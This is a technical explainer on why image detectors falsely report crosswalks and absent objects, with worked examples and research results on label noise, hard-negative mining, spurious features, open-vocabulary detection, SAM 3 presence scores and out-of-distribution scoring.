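Suppose a training set has 1,000 images with crosswalks, all of which show parallel pale bars, and 2,000 without, of which only 10 show such bars. The rule "parallel pale bars mean crosswalk" is right for 2,990 of the 3,000 images, or 99.7%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Once the network has learned this rule, very little error remains, so further training is unlikely to teach it that the bars should lie on a road or reach from one kerb to the other. If an operator then runs the network on 1,000 images of car parks without crosswalks, 300 of which show parallel pale bars, the same rule is wrong for 30% of the images.

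An ordinary test won't reveal the problem if the test images come from the same source as the training images. Berriel and colleagues reported 97.11% accuracy on their worldwide collection, and they gathered the training and test images by the same method. That result is out of date as a measure of what detectors can do, but many projects still take their labels from maps. Monicz, for example, also collected training images from crossings already on OpenStreetMap.

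Map labels contain errors too. Berriel and colleagues checked 44,175 of their satellite images by hand and found that 95.41% of the automatic labels were right. In New York, a network trained on automatic labels reached 93.74% accuracy against the hand-made labels, compared with 96.62% for one trained on hand-made labels.

A second study, *Automatic Large-Scale Data Acquisition via Crowdsourcing for Crosswalk Classification* (Berriel, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), measured the effect on false positives. The researchers collected 657,691 Google Street View images from Brazil. Their program labelled an image "crosswalk" if a mapped crossing lay between about 6 and 28 metres ahead, within a 70-degree field of view. It used only positions and compass headings, so if a lorry hid the crossing, the network still received the image labelled "crosswalk". A person checked 27,241 images and changed 17.36%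 of the labels, about three fifths of those from "crosswalk" to "no crosswalk".

The researchers trained one set of networks on the automatic labels and another after a person had checked the crosswalk images. The error rate on test images without a crosswalk fell from 6.0% to 3.1%, while the rate on images with one barely changed (5.4% and 5.5%). Wrong "crosswalk" labels in the training data therefore seem to have caused about half of the false positives, although part of the gain may be because the second set of networks had also learned the checker's definition of a crosswalk. The checker labeled very distant crosswalks, and those that did not cross the car's direction of travel, as "no crosswalk", and the test labels followed the same criteria.

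Many of the remaining false positives were arrows, writing and other road markings. Berriel and colleagues point out that the errors recur in particular situations, which suggests the networks needed more training images of those situations. But OpenStreetMap and Street View offered no automatic way to request images with arrows on the road. The researchers suggested digitally adding arrows and writing to existing images.

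The researchers' collection held 623,732 images labelled "no crosswalk". To keep a ratio of two to one, the networks trained on automatic labels used a random selection of only about 43,000 of them, and those trained on checked labels used about 26,000. The unused images probably included many examples of the arrows that caused the false detections, so the researchers may already have had many of the images they needed.

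### Hard-negative mining

Hard-negative mining is a way to find such images. It uses the detector's own mistakes to choose new training examples:

1. Train a detector on the available images.
2. Run it on a large pool of images that should contain no crosswalk.
3. Collect the images where it reports a crosswalk above the threshold, starting with the most confident.
4. Have a person check them and take out any that do contain a crosswalk.
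5. Add the rest to the training set as background and train again.
6. Repeat until the detector finds few new mistakes, then test it on images from places that were not in the pool.

Suppose the pool has 500,000 images, of which 5,000 show arrows on the road. If the detector wrongly detects a crosswalk in 20% of the arrow images and 0.5% of the rest, it returns about 1,000 images with arrows and 2,500 without. Arrows then appear in more than a quarter of the returned images, compared with about 1% of a random sample.

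The fourth step is easy to skip, but it keeps correct detections out of the collection of mistakes. Suppose the same pool also contains 1,500 real crosswalks missing from the map, and the detector finds 95% of them. Without the check, about 1,400 images of real crosswalks would join the collection and make up nearly 30% of the supposed mistakes. The next round of training would then teach the detector to reject real crosswalks.

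Hard-negative mining can also go wrong when every mined image has been checked correctly. A faded crosswalk and a striped shadow may produce almost the same features, in which case lowering the detector's score for the shadow also lowers its score for the crosswalk. Developers should therefore measure recall on worn and partly hidden crosswalks after each round, as well as count false detections. Mining can also find only the look-alikes that are in the image pool, so a pool made up entirely of road images won't teach the detector about roofs. Hard negatives are at least real photographs, unlike the synthesised outliers that some researchers use for fine-tuning.

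### When a cue alone triggers a class

Networks often learn to rely on features that merely tend to accompany the target, which researchers call shortcut learning. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach because there was no grass. They also cite earlier findings that image networks are biased towards texture (the fine repeated pattern of a surface) and towards backgrounds.

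Texture bias is awkward to apply to crosswalks because a crosswalk is itself close to a texture. It differs from hatching mainly in extent and position, since it runs across a road from one side to the other. A network that responds to local stripes and gives little weight to overall layout will miss that difference.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature correlated if it often appears with a class but does not imply it, as a bird feeder does with hummingbirds. The feature is spurious if a classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful if the classifier reports the class even when the feature appears without the class object. They searched for harmful features in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that many image networks are trained on.

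#### How the search works

The classifier they examined ends with 2,048 features. As in a crosswalk detector, the logit for a class is a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b

Here φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on are the features of image x, the w's are the weights for the class and b is a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the separate products w₁φ₁(x), w₂φ₂(x) and so on as a list, ψ(x), and computed this list for every training image of the class. Then they applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most. Each direction v gives one component, and its contribution to the logit is

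α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × ((ψ(x) − average ψ) · v)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. All the components' contributions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the logit, so we can say that one component raised the hummingbird logit by 5.7 on a given photograph and another lowered it by 1.

A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images. For hummingbirds, one component corresponded to photographs with a red feeder. About 15% of the training images showed the whole feeder, and another 15% showed part of it.

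To see what a component responds to, the researchers began with a plain grey image and altered it step by step to increase α. They used a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes, because an ordinary one produces meaningless noise. They did this for the 128 components with the largest variation in each class, and kept the ten whose images gave the class the highest confidence. A person then looked at each generated image next to the five training photographs with the largest α, with heat maps of the regions that mattered. They marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, the five photographs all contained that thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the class object. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes.

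#### Photographs with the cue and without the object

The researchers then used the components to find real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, and collected them in a test set called Spurious ImageNet. The table shows the confidence for ten of these photographs in each of four classes. Four ImageNet classifiers all assigned them to the wrong class.

| Class reported | What the photographs showed | Confidence |
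|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder, no hummingbird | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Freight car | Graffiti, no freight car | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Koala | Eucalyptus or other plants, no koala | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| Fireboat | Jet of water, no fireboat | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Two of five randomly chosen training photographs of fireboats had confidence scores of only 0.12 and 0.02, so an image of a water jet with no boat could score higher than a photograph of a fireboat.

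Graffiti is not one of the 1,000 classes, which partly explains the high scores for "freight car". But a missing class can't explain all of the errors, because some of the feeder photographs showed bees, which do have a class, and the classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird".

The examples show that a cue alone can be enough for a classifier to report an object. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers looked for photographs that activated the cue strongly. The classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so their exact scores are also out of date. The closest parallel for crosswalks is a false detection at a junction without stripes.

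#### Removing the cue from the score

Since the contributions add up to the logit, it is easy to take one away. The correction, called SpuFix, subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever it is positive:

corrected logit = f(x) − sum of max(α(x), 0) over the spurious components

If the hummingbird logit is 12 and the feeder contributes 5.7 of it, the corrected logit is 6.3. SpuFix subtracts only positive contributions, and it needs no retraining or new labels. Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred it to other classifiers by finding the direction in each network's features that best followed α over the training images. They report that it consistently reduced dependence on harmful cues, with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

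The method suits cues that are separate from the object. A hummingbird's beak and wings still identify it after the feeder's contribution is subtracted. If a crosswalk detector relied on junctions, a similar correction might work. It would not help much with railing shadows, because the stripes that cause the false detection are also the main evidence for a real crosswalk, and subtracting their contribution would lower the scores for both.

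### Evidence outside the predicted box

Neuhaus and colleagues studied classifiers, which don't draw boxes. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used COCO photographs of everyday objects to test the assumption that the evidence for a detection lies inside the box the detector draws.

They looked for a minimal sufficient set of pixels: a set that still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces all other pixels, and that contains no more pixels than it needs. To find one, their program covers different parts of the image, ranks the pixels by how much they matter, and uses the ranking to build up a set. It then computes

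share inside = (pixels of the set inside the box) / (all pixels of the set)

If 150 of a set's 200 pixels lie inside the box, the share is 0.75. The share was below 1 in 5,437 images (62.45%), so some of the pixels lay outside the box. For two of the detectors, YOLO and RT-DETR, the share tended to rise with confidence, though the rank correlation was modest (about 0.3).

This is more direct evidence than a list of errors, because it comes from changing the image and running the detector again. However, a set counts as partly outside whether one of its pixels or most of them lie there. The same image may have several minimal sets, and the one the program finds depends on the pixel value it uses to cover the rest of the image. The detector didn't train on anything like a few patches of cat on a blank background, so it may respond to them differently than to the full photograph.

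Applying the same test to the car park image would show whether the detector used context outside the box, which examining only the box's contents would not. If the smallest set of image regions that still produces a "crosswalk" detection consists of three shadow bars, the detector has probably mistaken a look-alike for the target. If the set includes the kerb or a stop line beside the box, context contributed too.

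### From one error to a feature

A single false detection on a striped shadow can't establish that the detector responds to stripes. The shadow also has strong contrast and lies on asphalt, and the camera looks straight down from the usual height. Any of these, alone or in combination, might have raised the score.

Existing studies only partly test which features detectors learn, mostly by changing a whole collection of images. *CrosswalkNet* compared detectors trained on colour and greyscale images. For the large model, recall was almost the same (0.933 and 0.932), but precision was 0.965 with colour and 0.946 without, so the share of detections that were false was about a third lower with colour. This suggests colour helps more with rejecting look-alikes than with finding crosswalks. Those look-alikes could include yellow hatching or bluish panels, but precision alone doesn't show which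 ones the colour model stopped detecting.

In *Crosswalk detection from satellite imagery for pedestrian network completion*, Verma and Ukkusuri used YOLOv5 on satellite images of four North American cities, and also tested a version of the images with every pixel turned fully black or fully white. The original images gave better results, which may mean the detector used more than the pattern of light and dark bars. But turning pixels black or white can also erase faded paint, so the result doesn't prove this.

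*Zebra Crossing Spotter* (2015), an early example of changing the viewpoint, searched satellite images for crossings and then checked each candidate in Street View. The satellite step found 97% of the crossings, but only 69% of its detections were right, and many of the false ones were patterns on roofs. The Street View check removed 58 of the 62 false detections and lost only 3 real crossings. The remaining four were of things very similar to crossings, such as outdoor staircases, which look striped from the ground as well as from above. For the roofs, the check changed more than the angle, because a roof may not be visible at all from street level.

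A researcher can find out what caused a particular detection by editing the image one property at a time and rerunning the detector after each edit.

| Change to the image | What a large fall in the score would suggest | Another possible reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the stripes with plain asphalt | The stripes matter | The edit also removes the contrast |
| Keep the stripes but make them fainter | Contrast matters | Faint stripes are harder to detect as stripes |
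| Move the stripes onto grass or a roof | The road surface matters | The edges of the pasted patch look unnatural |
| Make the spacing uneven, with the same number of bars | Regular spacing matters | The whole group becomes wider or narrower |
| Photograph the same place from another angle | Viewpoint matters | The apparent width of the bars changes too |

A single edit is rarely enough, for the reasons in the third column. Each edit needs a control edit that changes a similar area in a way that should make no difference, such as replacing one patch of plain asphalt with another. If the control lowers the score just as much, the editing itself caused the drop. Making the same changes to images of real crosswalks would show whether the detector uses the same features when it is right.

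Comparing logits is better than comparing confidences. A fall in confidence from 0.993 to 0.93 looks small, but the logit falls by nearly half, from 5 to 2.6.

Combining two changes can also reveal whether the features depend on each other. Suppose the railing shadows give these results:

| | On asphalt | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| With stripes | logit 2.6, confidence 0.93 | logit −0.5, confidence 0.38 |
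| Without stripes | logit −4, confidence 0.02 | logit −5, confidence 0.01 |

In this invented example, stripes raise the logit by 6.6 on asphalt but by only 4.5 on grass. They are the most important feature, but at a threshold of 0.5 they produce a false detection only on asphalt. "The detector responds to stripes" would therefore be true but incomplete. A developer who relied on that description would wrongly expect false detections on striped lawns, and might collect thousands of lawn images as hard negatives without adding any of car parks.

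The results might also hold for only one photograph. Repeating the edits on several dozen false detections, from different places and times of day, would show whether asphalt usually matters. Another detector may need its own tests, since detectors trained on different images can learn different features.

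## Detectors prompted with words for objects that are absent

The crosswalk detectors described so far can report only the classes in their training labels. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and the name of the target as input, so a user can switch from "crosswalk" to "fire hydrant" without retraining it. With some of these detectors, almost any word for an object absent from the image produces a confident false detection.

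### Two ways to combine a word with an image

An open-vocabulary detector computes features for each small patch of the image and for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. The two main designs differ in when they bring the two sets of features together.

A late-interaction detector, such as YOLO-World or OWLv2, processes the image and the prompt words separately until the end, when it compares the features of each image region with those of each word. A close match gives a high score. For a photograph of a dog, the scores for "tractor", "piano" and "crosswalk" can all be low.

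Early-fusion detectors, such as Grounding DINO, GLIP and LLMDet, mix the text into the image features before predicting any boxes. They do this with attention, which lets each image patch take in information from the prompt tokens, mostly from those that match it best. The features of a patch therefore depend on the prompt. This helps with phrases such as "the dog to the left of the bench", which late-interaction detectors handle poorly because they never relate the separate words to different parts of the image.

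### A tractor in a photograph of a dog

Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) show in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* that Grounding DINO confidently detects a "tractor" in a photograph of a golden retriever, even though the dog doesn't look like a tractor and nothing around it suggests farm machinery. They trace the error to the attention step.

For each patch, attention computes a matching score for every token in the prompt. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax, which some detectors also use to turn logits into confidences. The table uses invented scores for one patch of the dog.

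| Prompt | Matching scores | Weight on "tractor" |
|---|---|---|
| tractor | −4 | 1 |
| tractor, piano | −4 and −5 | 0.73 |
| tractor, dog | −4 and 3 | 0.001 |

"Tractor" matches the patch equally badly in all three rows. When it is the only word, it still gets the full weight, because the weights must add up to 1. The detector then adds information about tractors to the dog's features. A later step finds a distinct object there, compares its features with the word "tractor" and gets a good match. Real detectors repeat this over several layers and sets of weights, and each set must add up to 1.

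Adding a class that is in the image to the prompt usually prevents the false detection. When Ruis and colleagues added "grass", patches of lawn could attend to that word, and the detector no longer reported a tractor. Adding "piano" doesn't help, because the two absent classes share the attention weight. They suggest that the detector sets its confidence by comparing how much of each class the image features contain. An absent class would then get lower confidence than a present one, but could still get high confidence if every class in the prompt is absent.

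If this explanation is right, the choice of absent word should make little difference. Ruis and colleagues compared 57 common classes with 1,146 rarer ones, and both groups averaged 2.3 false detections per class per image. False detections rose moderately with the number of medium and large objects in the photograph (a correlation of 0.34). The detector seems to find prominent objects of any kind first, then give them whatever name the user has typed. A prompt of "crosswalk" could therefore produce a false detection on a parked lorry, even if the lorry has no stripes.

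### Counting false detections per absent class

To measure the problem, Ruis and colleagues used LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,203 object classes. Annotators did not check every photograph for every class, but each photograph has a list of classes that they confirmed to be absent. The researchers prompted each detector with one class at a time. Any detection of a class on the absent list was false, so they could calculate a background false-positive rate:

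FPRbg = (false detections above the threshold) / (prompts for absent classes)

This rate can exceed 1 because one prompt can produce several false boxes. LLMDet Swin-B, a mid-sized version of LLMDet, had a rate of 2.4 at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The paper describes a rate of 0.75 as a false detection on 75% of images, which is true only if no image has more than one false detection.

To measure how many correct detections are lost when the false-detection rate is lowered, Ruis and colleagues raised the confidence threshold until the rate fell to a chosen value, such as 0.05, or one false detection for every 20 absent-class prompts. They discarded all detections below that threshold, including those of classes that were present, and calculated average precision (AP) from the rest. A detector that scores detections of present objects clearly higher than false detections of absent ones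 should lose little AP.

| Detector | Design | AP with no limit on the rate | AP at a rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 |
| GLIP Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.464 | 0.140 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.125 |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 |

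By ordinary AP, LLMDet is far better than YOLO-World. Once false detections are limited to one in 20 prompts, it is far worse.

Standard tests did not reveal this problem because nearly every photograph in COCO and LVIS has at least one labelled object, and common training software removes those that have none. When a test prompts with all of a dataset's classes at once, the prompt therefore almost always names something in the photograph, and early-fusion detectors work well when it does. In security or medical imaging, by contrast, most images may contain no target.

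Later versions of Grounding DINO were trained on many more examples of absent classes, but Ruis and colleagues found that they still made confident errors, including detecting a red panda as Jenga blocks. The benefit of training can also be narrow. The original Grounding DINO had trained on COCO, and at a rate of 0.05 its AP was 0.413 on a test with COCO's classes, compared with 0.098 on LVIS, which uses the same photographs. LVIS's many rarer classes may explain some of that gap, but ordinary AP fell much less, from 0.546 to 0.396.

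### Attention sinks

Ruis and colleagues found a remedy that needs no retraining. They add a few neutral tokens, called attention sinks, to the prompt and treat them as extra classes. An image patch that matches none of the real words can attend to a sink instead. The program discards any detection labeled with a sink.

In the invented example, adding a sink with a matching score of 0 lowers the weight on "tractor" from 1 to 0.018. The prompt "dog", with a score of 3, keeps a weight of 0.95. A small or blurred dog with a score of 0.5 would keep only 0.62, so sinks can also weaken the evidence for real objects.

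A good sink has to attract more attention than an absent class but less than a present one, and the best choice varies by detector. Random numbers worked best for Grounding DINO, and the average of all the word features in the vocabulary for GLIP. For LLMDet, the researchers used the characters "[()]", which are common in text but don't name an object. They could choose between candidates using only 64 images from another collection. Training the sinks gave no improvement.

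With sinks, AP at a rate of 0.05 rose from 0.140 to 0.326 for LLMDet Swin-T, from 0.125 to 0.349 for LLMDet Swin-B, and from 0.098 to 0.152 for Grounding DINO. At the stricter rate of 0.01, OV-DINO's AP of 0.274 was still higher than the 0.223 of the best early-fusion detector with sinks.

Sinks lowered ordinary AP from 0.464 to 0.448 for LLMDet Swin-T, from 0.396 to 0.359 for Grounding DINO and from 0.333 to 0.302 for GLIP. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of these losses to real objects whose already low confidence fell below the threshold. For LLMDet Swin-B, AP rose from 0.466 to 0.499. LLMDet Swin-T lost more on the test with COCO's classes, falling from 0.590 to 0.519.

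The few remaining false detections were of things that resemble the target: a Labrador detected as a cocker spaniel, or an ordinary pumpkin detected as a jack-o'-lantern. Sinks are therefore unlikely to help much with railing shadows, which match the word "crosswalk" well and would attend to it even if a sink were available.

### A separate score for presence

Another approach is to have the model predict whether the target is in the image at all, separately from where it might be. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object. SAM 3 also mixes text into image features early on, but it has an additional learned component, the presence token, that produces one score for the whole image. The final confidence of each candidate object is

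confidence = (presence score) × (object's own score)

SAM 3 multiplies each candidate's own score by the image's presence score. If a candidate in a photograph of a dog scores 0.95 as a tractor but the presence score is 0.08, its confidence is 0.076, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. SAM 3 trains the presence score on images with and without the named object. It trains the candidates' own scores only on images that contain the object, so those scores can specialise in location.

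*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), an evaluation of SAM 3 on remote-sensing images, describes the presence score as the probability that the concept exists anywhere in the scene. In crosswalk mapping, a real crosswalk can therefore raise the confidence of a striped shadow in the same aerial photograph. If the crosswalk raised the presence score to 0.98, a shadow with its own score of 0.90 would have a confidence of 0.88, the product of the two. Cutting the photograph into smaller pieces could separate the crosswalk from the shadow, but each extra piece adds another chance of error.

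#### Measuring recognition on its own

Carion and colleagues measure recognition with the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL_MCC). It considers only whether the model reports anything for each pair of image and phrase, not where. If TP and FN are the numbers of present targets that the model reports and misses, and FP and TN are the numbers of absent targets that it reports and rejects, then

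IL_MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives about 0. Suppose a test has 50 pairs where the target is present and 50 where it is absent. A model that reports 48 of the present targets and 10 of the absent ones scores 0.77. If it reports 40 of the absent ones instead of 10, its score falls to 0.25, although its recall is still 96%.

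In tests with shortened training, adding the presence token raised IL_MCC from 0.77 to 0.82. Carion and colleagues also applied hard-negative mining to words as well as images, adding training phrases for absent things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly outlined. IL_MCC rose from 0.44 with none of these phrases to 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with 30. A separate score for how well the model outlined objects that were present barely changed (62.4 and 62.8 out of 100), so almost all the gain came from better recognition.

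People reach an IL_MCC of 0.94 on the public version of this test, compared with 0.82 for SAM 3. Carion and colleagues raised SAM 3's IL_MCC to 0.86 by replacing its presence score with one from a language model trained to check SAM 3's output.

#### Misleading objects

Rejecting "tractor" for a photograph of a dog is easier than rejecting a word that the image partly supports. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case with 2,146 edited photographs. Some edits changed an object's surface (a suitcase with a giraffe pattern, prompted with "giraffe"), others changed its surroundings (a teddy bear in snow, prompted with "polar bear"), and the rest changed its material (a dove turned into a crystal sculpture, prompted with "living dove"). The table gives the percentage of misleading prompts that each system accepted. Grounded SAM 2 passes Grounding DINO's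 boxes to a model that outlines their contents.

| System | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 |

YOLO-World lost almost no AP in the tractor-dog study, but here it accepted nearly half of the prompts. Late interaction evidently protects much better against unrelated words than against misleading ones. Checks by GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, more than halved SAM 3's errors on changed materials but increased its errors on changed surroundings.

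A railing shadow resembles the first group because it puts a crosswalk's pattern on ordinary ground, and the third because it has a crosswalk's shape without the paint. SAM 3's error rates were 10.3% on the first group and 66.3% on the third, so its error rate on striped shadows is hard to predict from this study. People also selected the edited images for being misleading, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary photographs.

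#### Phrases that the presence score rejects wrongly

A presence score can also suppress correct detections. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) tested SAM 3 on photographs that all contained transparent objects. The model reported something in 93% of them when prompted with "glass", but in only 1% when prompted with "see-through object". Yet a map that SAM 3 computes before applying the presence score located the objects almost equally well for both phrases. Someone searching for crosswalks should therefore test "crosswalk", "zebra crossing" and "pedestrian crossing" separately, since a phrase may produce few false detections only because it gets low presence scores even when a crosswalk is present.

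Wu and colleagues then disabled the presence score by fixing it at 1. They also built a successor, UNVEIL, which uses maps from the part of SAM 3 that located the glass. For UNVEIL, they trained a separate presence component on images that people had verified as not containing the target. The table gives percentages of prompts, averaged over several kinds of target.

| System | Reports something when the target is present | Reports nothing when it is absent |
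|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9 | 99.6 |
| SAM 3 with the presence score fixed at 1 | 90.5 | 22.4 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 82.8 | 38.4 |
| UNVEIL, one phrase at a time | 98.8 | 84.7 |

Without its presence score, SAM 3 rejected absent targets even less often than Grounded SAM 2, as expected from object scores trained only on images that contain the target. The full model's 99.6% rejection rate overstates its ability to recognise absence, because two of the three sets of absent targets used the phrases "camouflaged object" and "salient object" (one that stands out), which SAM 3 nearly always rejects even when such an object is present. UNVEIL was trained on these kinds of target and SAM 3 was not, so the comparison favours UNVEIL. When an everyday category was absent, UNVEIL reported nothing 98.0% of the time.

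In other settings, false alarms are a bigger problem than misses. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) found that SAM 3 had a very low miss rate but a very high false alarm rate on close-up images of eyes, especially for the iris and the white of the eye. Some of those tests used visual prompts instead of words, so the presence score may not account for all the errors.

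#### Losing the presence score in retraining

Developers who adapt SAM 3 to a specialised task can accidentally undo its ability to reject absent targets. In *SAM3-LoRA*, Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) retrained a small part of the model to find cracks, crumbling concrete and water leaks in tunnels. Ordinary labels list only the defects that are in an image, so every training prompt had a matching object. The model learned to give any prompt a high presence score, and when the researchers typed "car", it outlined a crack.

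To keep the model from detecting absent objects, Malaisree and colleagues also prompted it during training with every defect type missing from each image, and with up to three everyday objects such as "person" or "bicycle". The model was supposed to mark nothing for these prompts. The extra prompts needed no new labels, but the method relies on annotators not having overlooked any defects. Prompting with only a random selection of the missing defect types did not work well, because the model then marked the same region for all three defects.

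Malaisree and colleagues expect the model to reject unfamiliar words too, but warn that near-synonyms such as "fracture" may still make it detect cracks. All ten of their reported measures use prompts for defects that are present, so none of them measures how well the remedy works. A developer who retrains SAM 3 on aerial photographs of crosswalks would face the same risk, and should include photographs without crosswalks in both training and testing.

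### Asking GPT-4o about crosswalks

A general-purpose model that accepts images can also be asked directly whether an object is present. *OmniAcc* tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on aerial images of Oxford, Ohio. The researchers chose 100 patches with a crosswalk and 100 without, each 256 by 256 pixels. GPT-4o had no training on labelled crosswalks for this task. For each patch, it had to list signs for and against a crosswalk, name anything that might be misleading, and answer yes or no.

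The researchers presented the same patches in four ways. The last column follows from the precision and recall they report.

| Images given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | False "yes" answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 68.0% | 100% | 47 |
| Patch and road map as separate images | 83.3% | 35% | 7 |
| Road map drawn on the patch | 80.7% | 100% | 24 |
| Areas away from the road blurred | 96.1% | 99% | 4 |

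On plain patches, GPT-4o found every crosswalk but also reported one in almost half of the patches labelled as having none. Blurring everything away from the road removed most of these errors, possibly because it hid roofs, car parks and other look-alikes. But some of the 47 answers counted as false may have referred to real crosswalks on other roads, which blurring could also have hidden. For the patches with a road map, the researchers asked GPT-4o about one road, marked with a blue line, and told it to ignore crosswalks elsewhere. If they used the same labels for the plain patches, a patch with a crosswalk only on another road would have been labelled as having none.

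The researchers also improved the prompt by reviewing GPT-4o's mistakes. If those mistakes were on these 200 patches, the results would be better than on new ones.

GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent. When the road map was drawn on the patch, it answered correctly for some patches and wrongly for similar ones, particularly if they contained several kinds of road marking. When the patch and map were separate images, GPT-4o described a zebra crossing at the junction in one response but still answered no, because it could not work out where the blue line would lie.

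In one error on a plain patch, GPT-4o based its "yes" on two parallel white lines that seemed to connect the pavements. The same response included a warning that shadows from trees and buildings "could obscure or mimic crosswalk markings", but this did not change the answer. The warning does not show that a shadow caused the error, because shadows were already on the researchers' checklist.

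## Testing whether a detection falls outside the training classes

Attention sinks and presence scores reduce the confidence that a detector gives to an absent object. Developers can also leave the confidence unchanged and add a second test. After the detector proposes a box and a class, a separate formula measures how well the contents of the box fit the training classes, and the program drops the detection if the fit is poor. In the car park, the detector would still give the railing shadows a confidence of 0.93, but the detection would reach the map only if the shadows resembled the crosswalks in the training images.

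Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In work on object detectors, the term nearly always means detecting objects of a new class, such as a giraffe shown to a detector trained on horses.

### Three ways to score the fit

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest of the class confidences p(k) that softmax computes:

MSP = max over k of p(k)

In a softmax detector this is usually the confidence itself, so the test amounts to a stricter threshold.

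The energy score uses the logits z_1 to z_K directly and doesn't force them to share a total of 1:

E = −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

A lower energy means a better fit. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the same softmax confidence as −5, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −5.0 and the second has an energy of +5.0. The energy score can therefore reject a box that matches every class badly, which MSP can't do.

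The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and works with the features of the box, x:

d²(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

μ_c is the average of the features over training boxes of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each deviation from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

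Suppose a detector has only two features, one for stripes and one for kerbs. Crosswalks in the training images average 4.5 on both, with a standard deviation of 1 for stripes and 0.5 for kerbs. The table compares a real crosswalk with the shadow of a fence.

| | Real crosswalk | Fence shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe feature | 5 | 8 |
| Kerb feature | 4 | 2 |
| Logits (crosswalk, stop line, parking bay) | 5, 1, 0 | 6.9, 0.5, 0 |
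| MSP | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Energy | −5.0 | −6.9 |
| Squared distance | 1.25 | 37.25 |

MSP and energy both give the shadow a better score than the real crosswalk because the shadow's stripes are so strong. But the shadow is far from the average crosswalk. Its stripes are 3.5 standard deviations above average and its kerb is 5 below, so its squared distance is 3.5² + 5² = 37.25. If the features follow bell curves, about 95% of real crosswalks have a squared distance below 6. The shadow is even farther from the averages for the other two classes.

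A fence beside a pavement might cast a shadow with a stripe feature of 5 and a kerb feature of 3.5. The shadow's squared distance would be 4.25, so it would pass the test. The distance helps only if the features distinguish the shadow from the training classes.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually test these scores on detections from two sets of images, one with the classes the detector trained on and one without. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random familiar detection gets a better fit score than a random unfamiliar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar detections that pass a threshold set to keep 95% of familiar ones, so a lower value is better.

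Suppose one familiar detection has a fit score of 10, one scores 60, and 18 score above 65, eight of them above 75. Five unfamiliar detections score 5, 20, 30, 40 and 75. Pairing each familiar detection with each unfamiliar one gives 100 pairs. The familiar detection scores higher in all 20 pairs with the 5, in 19 pairs with each of the 20, 30 and 40, and in 8 pairs with the 75. That is 85 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 85%. A threshold of 60 keeps 19 of the 20 familiar detections and one of the five unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 20%.

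If the scores of 20, 30 and 40 all rise to 62, AUROC falls only to 82%, but four of the five unfamiliar detections now pass the threshold, which raises FPR95 to 80%. Someone who has to choose one threshold for a crosswalk map should look at FPR95 first.

Both measures cover only the boxes that the detector reports. An FPR95 of 20% means that the test fails to reject a fifth of the unfamiliar detections. This figure doesn't give the share of images with a false detection, which also depends on how often the detector reports a box.

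### Open-set detection, VOS and SAFE

Dhamija and colleagues formalised the problem for detectors in 2020. In their examples, detectors trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes reported unfamiliar objects as a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. In another example, a detector reported a train on plain background with a confidence of 0.86. They also found that the "objectness" score in early YOLO detectors, which was supposed to give the probability that a box contained a known object, was high for many unknown objects.

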